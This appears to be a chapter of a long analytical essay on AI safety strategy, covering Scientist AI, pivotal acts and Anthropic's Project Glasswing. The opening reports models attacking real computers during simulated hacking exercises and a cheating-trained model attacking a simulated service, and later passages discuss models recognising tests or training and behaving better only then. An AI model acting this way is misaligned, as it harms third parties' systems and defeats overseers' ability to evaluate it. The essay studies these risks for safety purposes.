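Anthropic built a simulated exercise like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, with another AI trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake, so the second part of the sum was zero. The newer models did better partly because they were less likely to decide that they were in a simulation, and partly because they behaved better when they did. Because the exercise was simulated,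 these rates can't show how the models would treat real people. The second part is also not always zero outside the laboratory. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Training can also weaken a disposition. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure and stop. Employees found the version without this practice much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls that a mistake and thinks the lack of practice probably made the model more reckless. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary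 Claude models in the test did so.

A disposition that training has put into a finished model is passive, even if the developer must build it again, with the same care, for each new model. EBR-II was passively safe in the same way, although someone had to manufacture its fuel correctly and a badly made core might not have shut itself down.

The important difference is that Argonne's engineers could predict what their reactor would do, while Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave so recklessly. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic has since added such exercises, which should help with this particular failure, but it warns that more capable models may recognise when someone is testing them and behave better only then.

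## Scientist AI and other designs meant to be safe by lacking goals

Mythos 5 attacked real computers because it was trying to finish an exercise and misjudged which parts of it were real. A system that wasn't trying to finish anything could make the same misjudgement without doing harm. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build such a system. He calls it Scientist AI and intends it to explain the world and predict events without preferring one outcome to another. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported his view that people can have the rewards of AI without agents, AI systems that make plans and carry them out.

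Scientist AI challenges the claim that safety requires upkeep, because its safety would come from having no tendency to do harm. It would still have as much general capability as its makers could give it, so it doesn't challenge the claim that useful and dangerous skills come together.

### Tools, services and three properties

The idea dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He criticised the institute, now called MIRI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. Like an agent, a tool works out which action would best achieve some aim, but it shows the result to a person instead of acting on it, just as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. Yudkowsky replied that a route is easy to judge because drivers care about only a few things, such as time, whereas a plan to cure a disease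 has countless consequences, and the tool would need to know which of them its user would want to hear about. The essayist Gwern Branwen also argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that agents would outcompete tools even if tools were safe.

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether general capability has to belong to a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. One might design circuits, another might test them, and others might develop new services. Together they could do whatever people wanted from a general agent, much as a hospital can treat almost anything although no single doctor can. The design's weakness is that people have to keep the services separate, even though combining them would often save time and money.

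In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous and fairly intelligent on the road, but it can't do anything else. Aguirre would let developers build powerful systems with one or two of the three properties, but wants governments to stop them from combining all three. Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but have very little autonomy.

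These proposals describe what a safe system should be like in much more detail than how to train one. Bengio's plan is more developed because it specifies what the training should reward.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the system into two parts. The first is a world model, which proposes theories to explain a fixed set of observations D. It gives each theory T a weight:

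P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T).

L(T) is the number of bits needed to write down the theory T, and P(D | T) is how likely the data D would be if T were true. Short theories that fit the data get the most weight. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another must give the data 1,024 times the probability to end up with the same weight.

The second part is an inference machine, which answers questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, it estimates the probability that Y is true by averaging over the theories. In simplified form,

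P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data equally well. One predicts an 80% chance of liver damage and the other predicts none. The machine should answer 40%. An ordinary neural network might settle on one of the theories and confidently give its answer, because standard training doesn't penalise it for ignoring an equally good alternative.

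Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. The world model can generate as many practice examples as the network needs, so Bengio and colleagues expect the network's accuracy to keep improving with more computing power, even without new data. But they concede that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields and have not yet shown that the methods work at a larger scale.

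Another problem is that internet text contains false statements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes relabeling nearly all of this text before training. If a company states on its website that its drug is safe, the training data would record that the company said so, and the drug's actual safety would be a separate unknown. The system would consider "the drug is safe" as one possible explanation of the company's statement, alongside others such as the company's wish to sell the drug. A user who asks whether the drug is safe should then get a probability that it is, rather than an imitation of what people usually write about it.

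That depends on the system learning to separate facts from claims, even in subjects where it rarely sees a confirmed fact. The 2026 paper treats this as an assumption to be tested by experiment. It also lists what the relabelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. LawZero was still developing the system in July 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia has donated computing resources to help train and test the system's main components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

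### Why its designers expect it to have no goals

Bengio's team considers an AI dangerous as an agent only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it could act only by outputting probabilities. The team defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no such preference if its training rewards only accuracy, but it would acquire one if the developer counted each cat photograph twice during training.

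The central rule for training, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that nothing in the training may reward the system for what happens after people read its answers. For example, a forecaster paid for being right about elections could study the polls more carefully, or could publish a forecast that discourages one side's voters and so makes itself true. Scientist AI would train on a fixed record of the past, where the second method would not be rewarded. Under the rule, developers could not even choose between two versions by how well their forecasts turned out in use. They could add those results to the data for a later system, but only as more observations.

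Some predictions still affect what they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Either prediction could be correct, so a system with a hidden preference could choose between them without being wrong. In the 2026 design, ordinary program code outside the network makes that choice and has to follow written rules that people can audit. Users could also ask the system what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

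The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't pursue a project from one day to the next unless someone supplied the history. A theory that included a hidden goal would be longer than the same theory without one, so it would start with a lower probability. But ten extra bits lower that probability only about a thousandfold, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a dangerous goal.

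### From a cure to a plan

Bengio told Time that a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth having if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions of people. A hospital asking Scientist AI for such a cure is therefore a useful example.

Suppose a tumour has stopped responding to a drug, and two explanations are equally likely. Either the tumour cells pump the drug out, or the protein that the drug attacks has changed shape. The hospital asks the system which experiment would best distinguish between these explanations. One option is to block the pump and see whether the drug works again. The chance that it will is 90% under the first explanation and 10% under the second. Either result would leave the hospital 90% confident in one explanation, reducing its uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. An experiment whose results were equally likely under both explanations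 would gain nothing. People then run the pump experiment and find that the drug works again, while the system has so far only made predictions.

Next, the hospital asks for a medicine that blocks the pump. A separate program generates candidate molecules, and Scientist AI estimates for each molecule m

P(patient survives | patient takes m).

The answer is now dual-use, because a user who reverses the order of the list gets poisons, as the makers of MegaSyn did. This can happen even if Scientist AI has no goal or plan.

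The hospital then asks how to get the medicine made and approved by 2030. A program searches for the sequence of actions a with the highest

P(medicine in use by 2030 | a).

Together, these parts make a system that plans as well as predicts. Scientist AI models the world, the hospital's deadline determines how plans are scored, and the program searches for plans that score well. Although none of these parts has a hidden agenda, the search could rank a plan that conceals a side effect from the regulator first, because concealing it might raise the chance of approval.

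Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking an AI for action plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking even with no reward involved, because picking the most probable route to a goal resembles maximising a reward.

### When the answer is the danger

Nate Soares warns that a plan can be dangerous no matter who wrote it. The hospital's staff, for example, might follow the plan without noticing what it does to the regulator.

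Bengio proposes having Scientist AI check the plan before anyone sees it. The program around the system would use it to estimate how much releasing the plan, rather than withholding it, raises the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the plan. The check also covers several reasonable readings of a rule such as "do not deceive officials", and can flag the plan if it would break any of them.

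This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument that people can't inspect a plan that draws on things they don't know. In Bengio's design the checker must be at least as capable as the planner, so people don't have to work out every effect themselves, but they still have to specify what counts as harm. The 2026 paper concedes that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that an imperfect definition is enough for this design, because nothing trains the Predictor (the network that estimates the probabilities) to get around it.

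A person might still get around it by asking for a dangerous plan in pieces. If the program withholds only answers that at least double the odds of harm, ten answers that each multiply the odds by 1.6 would all pass, but together they would raise the odds about 110-fold if their effects multiply. The paper sets a separate limit on total risk, but checking each answer doesn't guarantee that the total stays under it, so the paper has to assume that an honest system would keep to the limit. The program could consider earlier questions, though this would be harder if they came from different accounts.

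The check also depends on silence being safe. Silence is usually safe when the question is about viruses, but not when a doctor urgently needs to know the right dose for a patient. The 2026 paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

### Adding a loop

Suppose the hospital carries out the first step of its plan, reports the result to Scientist AI, asks for the next step, and keeps repeating this. The staff and the machine together now behave like an agent. If a program replaces the staff, the result is an AI agent that operates without people. Writing that program could take much less work than training the network, and the network wouldn't have to change.

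Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could use Scientist AI as an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back what happens. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, with security measures and laws to deal with people who try to remove the block. They say technical solutions alone can't remove the risk.

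This is a serious concession, because the design's main attraction is that it would be safe by nature. The network has no goals of its own, but somebody can give it one. If a company keeps the network on its own servers, the block might work well, as Fable 5's classifiers mostly do. But safety would then depend on the block continuing to work, and anyone who stole the network could run it without the block.

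A loop around Scientist AI might still be safer than today's agents. People could read its goal in the program, whereas an ordinary agent's goals come partly from training and may differ from what its developers intended. The 2025 paper suggests that an agent made from Scientist AI, with its checks in place, would be a good starting point for safer agents. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions of the design, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). But a readable goal can still be a bad one or have loopholes, as in the hospital example, where the deadline was clear and deceiving the regulator still helped to meet it.

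### Whether training could produce goals anyway

Rob Bensinger worried that an AI that learned to direct its own thinking might also learn to steer events outside itself. Scientist AI would have to direct its thinking. Its 2026 design includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that might help with a question, and the Explainer has to learn which thoughts are worth pursuing.

Bengio and colleagues reply that directing thoughts towards an accurate answer is different from directing the world, and that their training rewards only the first. The Explainer writes its statements in ordinary language and the Predictor rates each one, so an unsupported step should get a low probability. Bengio and colleagues admit that this might not reveal thoughts the network can't put into words.

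Their main argument is a theorem about how likely the training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the check in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm above an agreed limit. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply the share in a band. Then

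P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band) ≤ Σ P(band) × C × R = C × R,

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The proof is short and correct, so the safety argument depends on the sizes of R and C. The paper predicts that R will be tiny because serious harm would take many false reassurances that all fit together, which random errors would hardly ever produce. It predicts that C will be modest because nothing in the training points towards harm.

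Both expectations are reasonable, but R would be very hard to measure where it matters most. A random network almost never predicts the world well, so researchers can't draw random networks until they have enough competent ones to inspect. Yudkowsky's position implies that C could be enormous. If the easiest way to answer hard questions is to build a general planner inside the network, training will find planners far more often than chance would, and planners may be dangerous far more often than other networks with the same loss. Defenders of the design can fairly reply that a hidden planner would still lose by lying during training, since the training has to include questions about harm.

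It might not lie during training, though, if it could tell when training was over. In an experiment on LawZero's own list of research, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn from a few examples to distinguish dropout, a disturbance developers have used in training, from random noise of a kind developers sometimes add when a model is in use. The researchers discuss the possibility that models could use such signals to recognise training. This makes good behaviour in training weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, though it doesn't show that any model has hidden goals.

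A toy case in the 2026 paper shows what a stricter form of consequence invariance would rule out. A marker moves left or right along a line, and published predictions influence its direction. The set-up is symmetric about 0, so a Predictor that satisfies the condition must push the marker right from −3 exactly as hard as it pushes it left from +3. It therefore can't drive the marker to +5 from both positions, but it could drive it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The condition protects only against goals that break a symmetry of this kind, and the paper doesn't analyse how many real goals do.

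*AI and World Models* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about using neural networks at all. It argues that nobody can prove general results about a Scientist AI built from them, because nobody has a workable theory of what they do inside. The theorem partly avoids this objection because it needs only the values of R and C. But without a theory of the network, people have to estimate those values by experiment or trust an argument about them. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

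### Competing with agents

Gwern's objection would apply even if every part of the design worked. He argued that a tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice, so a business that uses agents will be faster and cheaper. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to do.

Scientist AI partly addresses the second point, because it can work out which experiment would be most informative. The importance of the first point depends on the field. If an experiment on mice takes three months, a day's delay while a scientist reads the proposal hardly matters. But a programmer can test a software change in seconds, so the same delay would make the tool far slower than an agent.

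Bengio acknowledged in an interview reported by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. A company would also have to change a lot to adopt his design. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the way developers train the best models.

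LawZero's most practical reply is that Scientist AI could work alongside agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the chance was too high. A company could then keep its agents and buy a safeguard for them. But the safeguard has to be as capable as the agent it checks, and it may fall behind if only companies that build agents can afford to train the most capable models. In the short term, Bengio's team plans to build a version of the safeguard from existing language models. Because those models were trained to imitate people, this version would lack the main protection against hidden goals.

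Bengio and colleagues also hope that a safer source of medicines and scientific discoveries would make it easier for governments to agree on limits on agents, since people would have less to give up. That seems plausible for medicine, but having this safer source is less likely to persuade an army that wants autonomous weapons or a company that wants to replace its office staff.

### Which routes to harm it would close

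If the assumptions hold, Scientist AI's Predictor would have no goals of its own, which would rule out harm from misalignment in the Predictor itself. Its developers would have to train it correctly, just as the builders of EBR-II had to make its core correctly, but nobody would have to keep a classifier running to stop it from pursuing its own ends. Success would therefore refute the strongest version of the upkeep claim, that a powerful AI always needs working safeguards against its own goals. The protection would not extend to an agent built around the Predictor.

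People could still misuse such a system. The 2026 paper explicitly excludes cases where people deliberately use an honest Predictor for harm. An accurate, goal-free system might even help them more than a less honest one, since it would have no goal that misleading them about which poison works would serve.

Dangerous discoveries would also remain possible, and a system that sped up research could bring them sooner. The check on harmful answers would catch some of them, but only where existing evidence points to the danger. The safety claim in the 2026 paper is relative to what the system can infer from its data, and the paper leaves open whether the data are good enough to reveal every hazard. An honest predictor with only the evidence that the Castle Bravo designers had might have assigned some probability to their supposedly inert lithium reacting, but it could also have made the same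 mistake they did.

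## One developer holds back: weak systems, pivotal acts and the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Even if LawZero builds Scientist AI exactly as planned, other companies can keep building agents. Points 4 to 7 of Yudkowsky's list are about this problem, and they apply to the developer of any safe AI because they concern what everyone else does.

### How the argument reaches the pivotal act

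In point 4 of the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people can't simply decide not to build AGI. GPUs, the chips that run most AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The number would keep rising, because better chips and algorithms reduce the share of the world's computing power needed to build the same system. If all the powerful developers agreed to stop, he says, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress also stopped everywhere on Earth.

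Point 5 applies this to a developer who builds only a weak system. That developer's product is safe, but someone else builds the dangerous one. In point 6 Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few developers have a powerful AI, somebody has to use it to stop the others. This is the pivotal act, and his usual example is to "burn all GPUs". He says he doesn't advocate it. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power needed, and he thinks the real candidates are too far outside ordinary politics for people to discuss.

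He uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI, asking whether each could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He says many proposals fail because the system they describe either couldn't do this or wouldn't be easy to align if it could. A system that could do it would have to work in a very complicated open environment, and he thinks it would need nanotechnology, so its builders would have to trust it with the same skills they fear.

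Point 7 is about the pivotal weak act, which would stop other developers but need only an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky says no such act exists. If he is right about all four points, a developer who wants to save the world needs an AI that isn't passively safe and has to keep it safe some other way.

### Whether a pivotal weak act could exist

In one argument for point 7, Yudkowsky argues that people can't stop AI development now because the developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try. An AI that could stop them would therefore have to do things that people couldn't work out for themselves. He concludes that such an AI wouldn't be weak enough to be safe.

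Yudkowsky's conclusion needs another premise, that stopping determined rivals takes broad skill. Without it, an AI might succeed where people fail because it is faster or cheaper, not because it is more intelligent in general, just as a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person and is still safe. The premise is plausible if the AI has to defeat the rivals itself, since they will respond to whatever it does. It is less plausible if the AI only has to produce evidence that persuades governments, which already have the power to close a laboratory.

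His example of a weak act that wouldn't work is having GPT-4 make scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He is surely right about that one, but it doesn't rule out every other weak act. Otherwise he mostly asserts the point, writing that "there's no reason why it should exist". In point 11 he adds that nobody knows of a pivotal weak act, "and not for want of people looking for them".

A failed search is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a pivotal weak act exists, and that the search would have found it half the time if it did. After the search fails, the chance is

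(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If the search had a 90% chance of finding a pivotal weak act that existed, its failure lowers the chance that one exists to about 2%. Yudkowsky was describing a search by one small community, before anyone had used a system as capable as Mythos Preview, so it is hard to say which figure is closer. Still, someone whose plan depends on a pivotal weak act ought to be able to name one, and the failed search is a good reason not to rely on finding one later.

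Rob Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* states the requirement more loosely. It allows for "some other way to pause AGI development and proliferation" besides a pivotal act, provided the pause lasts as long as researchers need. An international agreement could count, and it wouldn't need an AI to bring it about. Bensinger thinks such an agreement is very unlikely, but that is a judgement about politics that doesn't follow from how AI works.

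### Christiano's alternative

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts much of Yudkowsky's picture but rejects the idea that a pivotal act is necessary. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately taking power from people, and that getting everyone not to build it would require a kind of cooperation that has often failed. But he thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger through many contributions, none of them decisive. It can speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. It can also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Software flaws are one example, since a rogue AI can break into fewer computers if somebody has already fixed the flaws.

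Christiano also thinks burning GPUs is an odd plan. A laboratory able to do that worldwide could impose any other policy it liked, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He concedes that restricting powerful computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky's very low estimate of humanity's chances. If so, it makes little sense to give up on politics in favour of a plan that its own advocate expects to fail.

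Much of the disagreement is about timing. Christiano expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time it can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He expects early systems to complete large projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback, with many people involved at first. Yudkowsky had argued in point 11 that cheap, safe practice couldn't prepare an AI for anything pivotal. Christiano says this argument doesn't account for the kind of system developers are likely to build.

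Yudkowsky had already answered the idea of modest contributions in his list. He grants that some would be "cool" but says they won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year later. Christiano admits that faster alignment research doesn't remove the problem, since the AIs might also fail to solve it.

A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose six developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If modest contributions halve each developer's annual risk once, at the start, that chance rises to 0.975⁶⁰, or about 22%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and contributions halve it every year after the first, the chance rises to about 54% and stays close to that in later years. No single contribution in this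 last case is pivotal, but together they achieve most of what a pivotal act would.

However, the model keeps the number of developers at six, and according to point 4 that number will grow. If it doubled every year while each developer's risk halved, the two changes would cancel and the chance would fall back to about 5%. So Christiano needs each developer's risk to fall faster than the number of developers grows. Yudkowsky can accept that modest contributions help and still doubt that they will help quickly enough.

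Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, takes a position between them. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which leaves open what form the protection takes. The system would still need to include a sufficiently capable aligned AI. Kosoy therefore drops the demand for one dramatic act but keeps Yudkowsky's claim that weak AI won't be enough.

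### Critch on the danger of planning one

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects even to planning pivotal acts. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), written in April, two months before Yudkowsky published the list, addresses an argument Critch had heard from dozens of people. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first developer should therefore use its AI to destroy its competitors' hardware.

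His practical objection is that holding such a plan damages a company and its relations with others. A company that intends to attack its rivals one day has to hire staff who can tolerate this, and other institutions won't want to work with it. As it grows, its employees may start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once it has a powerful system, it will be under pressure to act before anyone can stop it. Former employees will also tell its competitors about the plan, which will give those competitors reason to fear for their property and physical safety, and to race harder.

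Critch also thinks the argument overlooks everyone outside the company. Long before AGI, a developer will have systems that it can show to influential people who didn't believe such things were possible, and those people can help regulate the industry. He favours humanity having ways to shut down hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan the shutdown.

One commenter replied that most people who favour pivotal acts have given up on persuading anyone else. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make it care. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for a pivotal act depend on a political forecast.

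Critch followed up in June 2022 with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in which he answers point 7 directly and favors a gradual process involving many institutions and states. One of his examples is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

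Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Critch's follow-up, asking what "way more secure" meant, who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague proposal can sound gentler than it is. His questions show that Critch's process would also need coercion at some point. That process would still differ from a company acting alone, because citizens have at least some ways to restrain a government and hardly any to restrain a company with overwhelming power.

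Another defender of pivotal acts argued that "safer" can mean either causing less harm or preventing more of it. When the US drug regulator delayed COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but many more people were harmed by the lack of testing. Similarly, a careful AI developer who refuses to act could avoid causing a disaster but fail to prevent one. The same defender wanted to discuss milder pivotal acts, such as making fast computer copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene more selectively. That would still require very advanced AI, so it isn't a pivotal weak act.

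A later essay, *AI regulation may be more important than AI*, agrees with Yudkowsky about the problem but not the solution. It argues that the leading laboratories don't seem to be planning a pivotal act, so aligning their AI won't stop someone else from building an unaligned one, and that only global regulation of hardware or data will.

Events in 2026 partly support Critch. After Anthropic and others demonstrated how well AI could hack, the US government briefly restricted Fable 5. So outsiders acted on evidence, but they only limited who could use a finished model, which is a much weaker step than stopping anyone from building one.

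### What Project Glasswing achieved

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The only others outside the company with access were testers. Anthropic warned at the launch of Project Glasswing that skills like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to developers who weren't committed to deploying them safely. It wanted defenders to use the model before that happened.

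Anthropic had already built the stronger system and held back only its release, so this was not the restraint that point 5 describes. But Glasswing is a good measure of how much time a leading developer can gain for everyone else, and of what people can do with that time.

The partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that they had found more than 10,000 serious ones (rated high or critical). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000, 400 of them serious.

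Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of people, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic keeps a running count of the open-source flaws it has reported, whatever their severity. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the 22 May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a mailing list for security specialists, and Anthropic (2026) gives the 2 November figures.

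| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| The rest | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if nobody found another. Some of the reports are probably wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic may also not know about every patch, though a patch protects only the people who install it.

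Outside critics are harsher. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied in June that the model was better than others at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic's data amounted to "trust us". In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 of them added since September. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629, and part of the difference may come from fixes that Anthropic hasn't yet marked in its public ledger. VulnCheck also found that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the analysis for a security magazine.

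Schneier may be largely right about finding flaws, although Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at exploiting them. Anthropic itself says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. In the three weeks after it launched a security product for businesses, customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Anthropic's reports by November. The businesses were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to fix it.

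Glasswing therefore did a little of what Christiano and Critch hope for by making some software harder to attack, which uses up a little free energy. It is a very long way from an immune system for the internet. It did nothing to stop anyone from building a stronger AI, so it wasn't a pivotal act of any kind.

### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. According to HaystackID, a company newsletter, OpenAI released a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. If that version was built on GPT-5.5, as its name suggests, a rival had comparable skill within about a month of Glasswing's start.

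Anthropic was also quick to sell the hacking skill. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access. It also said that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had built. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public with its hacking skill blocked, and in July it released Opus 5, which came close to Mythos Preview at hacking. Selected defenders therefore had exclusive use of a model of this kind for between one and three and a half months, depending on which later model one counts.

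Open-weight models matter more for the argument, because their developers can't recall them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trailed the best models by about four months, and in July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Both figures measure progress on tests, and a model can catch up on a test sooner than in actual use, particularly if its developers trained it with that test in mind.

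Yudkowsky's guess in 2022 was similar. If five more developers arrive at even intervals over two years, the first arrives after a little under five months. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted an even quicker spread, saying that many other companies would probably have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If "many" means at least five, then five rivals would have such models within 14 months of the start of Glasswing. But Yudkowsky was talking about AI that could destroy the world, which might be much harder to copy than AI that is good at hacking. The similarity therefore supports his general picture of rivals catching up more than his specific estimate.

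### What a delay is worth

If only the leading developer refrains from building a dangerous system, and its nearest rival continues at the same pace, this delays the danger by the time the rival is behind. That is four to seven months on the measured lags, and perhaps only one month if the rival is another leading company.

The gain could be smaller, because customers, investors and staff who leave the leader may go to the rival. If the rival then works 25% faster, it would do four months' work in 3.2 months.

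But the rival may also slow down if it has been learning from the leader. Followers read leaders' papers, copy their products and sometimes train their own models on the leader's answers. If a share s of the rival's progress depends on new work from the leader, and the leader stops supplying it, the delay becomes

L / (1 − s).

With L = 4 months, a share s of one quarter gives 5.3 months, and a share of one half gives 8 months. Nobody has measured s well. It also matters whether the leader stops building or just stops publishing. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, rivals couldn't train on its answers, but they learned from the announcement that a model with such skills was possible.

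People can also use the delay to improve defences. If maintainers repair r flaws a month, they repair r × L during a delay of L months. Open-source maintainers patched about 99 of Anthropic's reported flaws a month between May and November. At that rate, they would patch about 400 in four months and 700 in seven. Doubling the number of people who write patches would help as much as doubling the delay, and is probably much easier to arrange. However, repairing one flaw in a widely used program may do more good than repairing a hundred in programs that hardly anybody uses.

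Even when a patch exists, it doesn't always reach users in time. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the Linux operating system that a researcher at Anthropic reported. Linux's developers released a fix in mid-October, but at the end of the month two of the most widely used versions of Linux still didn't include it.

If all the leading developers stop together, L becomes the lag of the fastest developer outside the agreement, which could be much longer. Yudkowsky objects in point 4 that even this delay runs out. Suppose the remaining developers have one-sixteenth of the computing power that a dangerous system needs, and better chips and algorithms halve that requirement every eight months. After four halvings, or 32 months, they can build it. But the leading developers do much of the research that lowers this requirement. If halving took 16 months without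 them, the delay would be more than five years.

So Yudkowsky is right that such an agreement only gains time, but it could gain roughly ten times as much as one developer can alone. He accepts that researchers would eventually solve alignment if they had enough time and could recover from failed attempts, so even on his view a few more years could matter a great deal.

### Pledges, pauses and calls for pacing

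Anthropic used to pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. A new version took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under this version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

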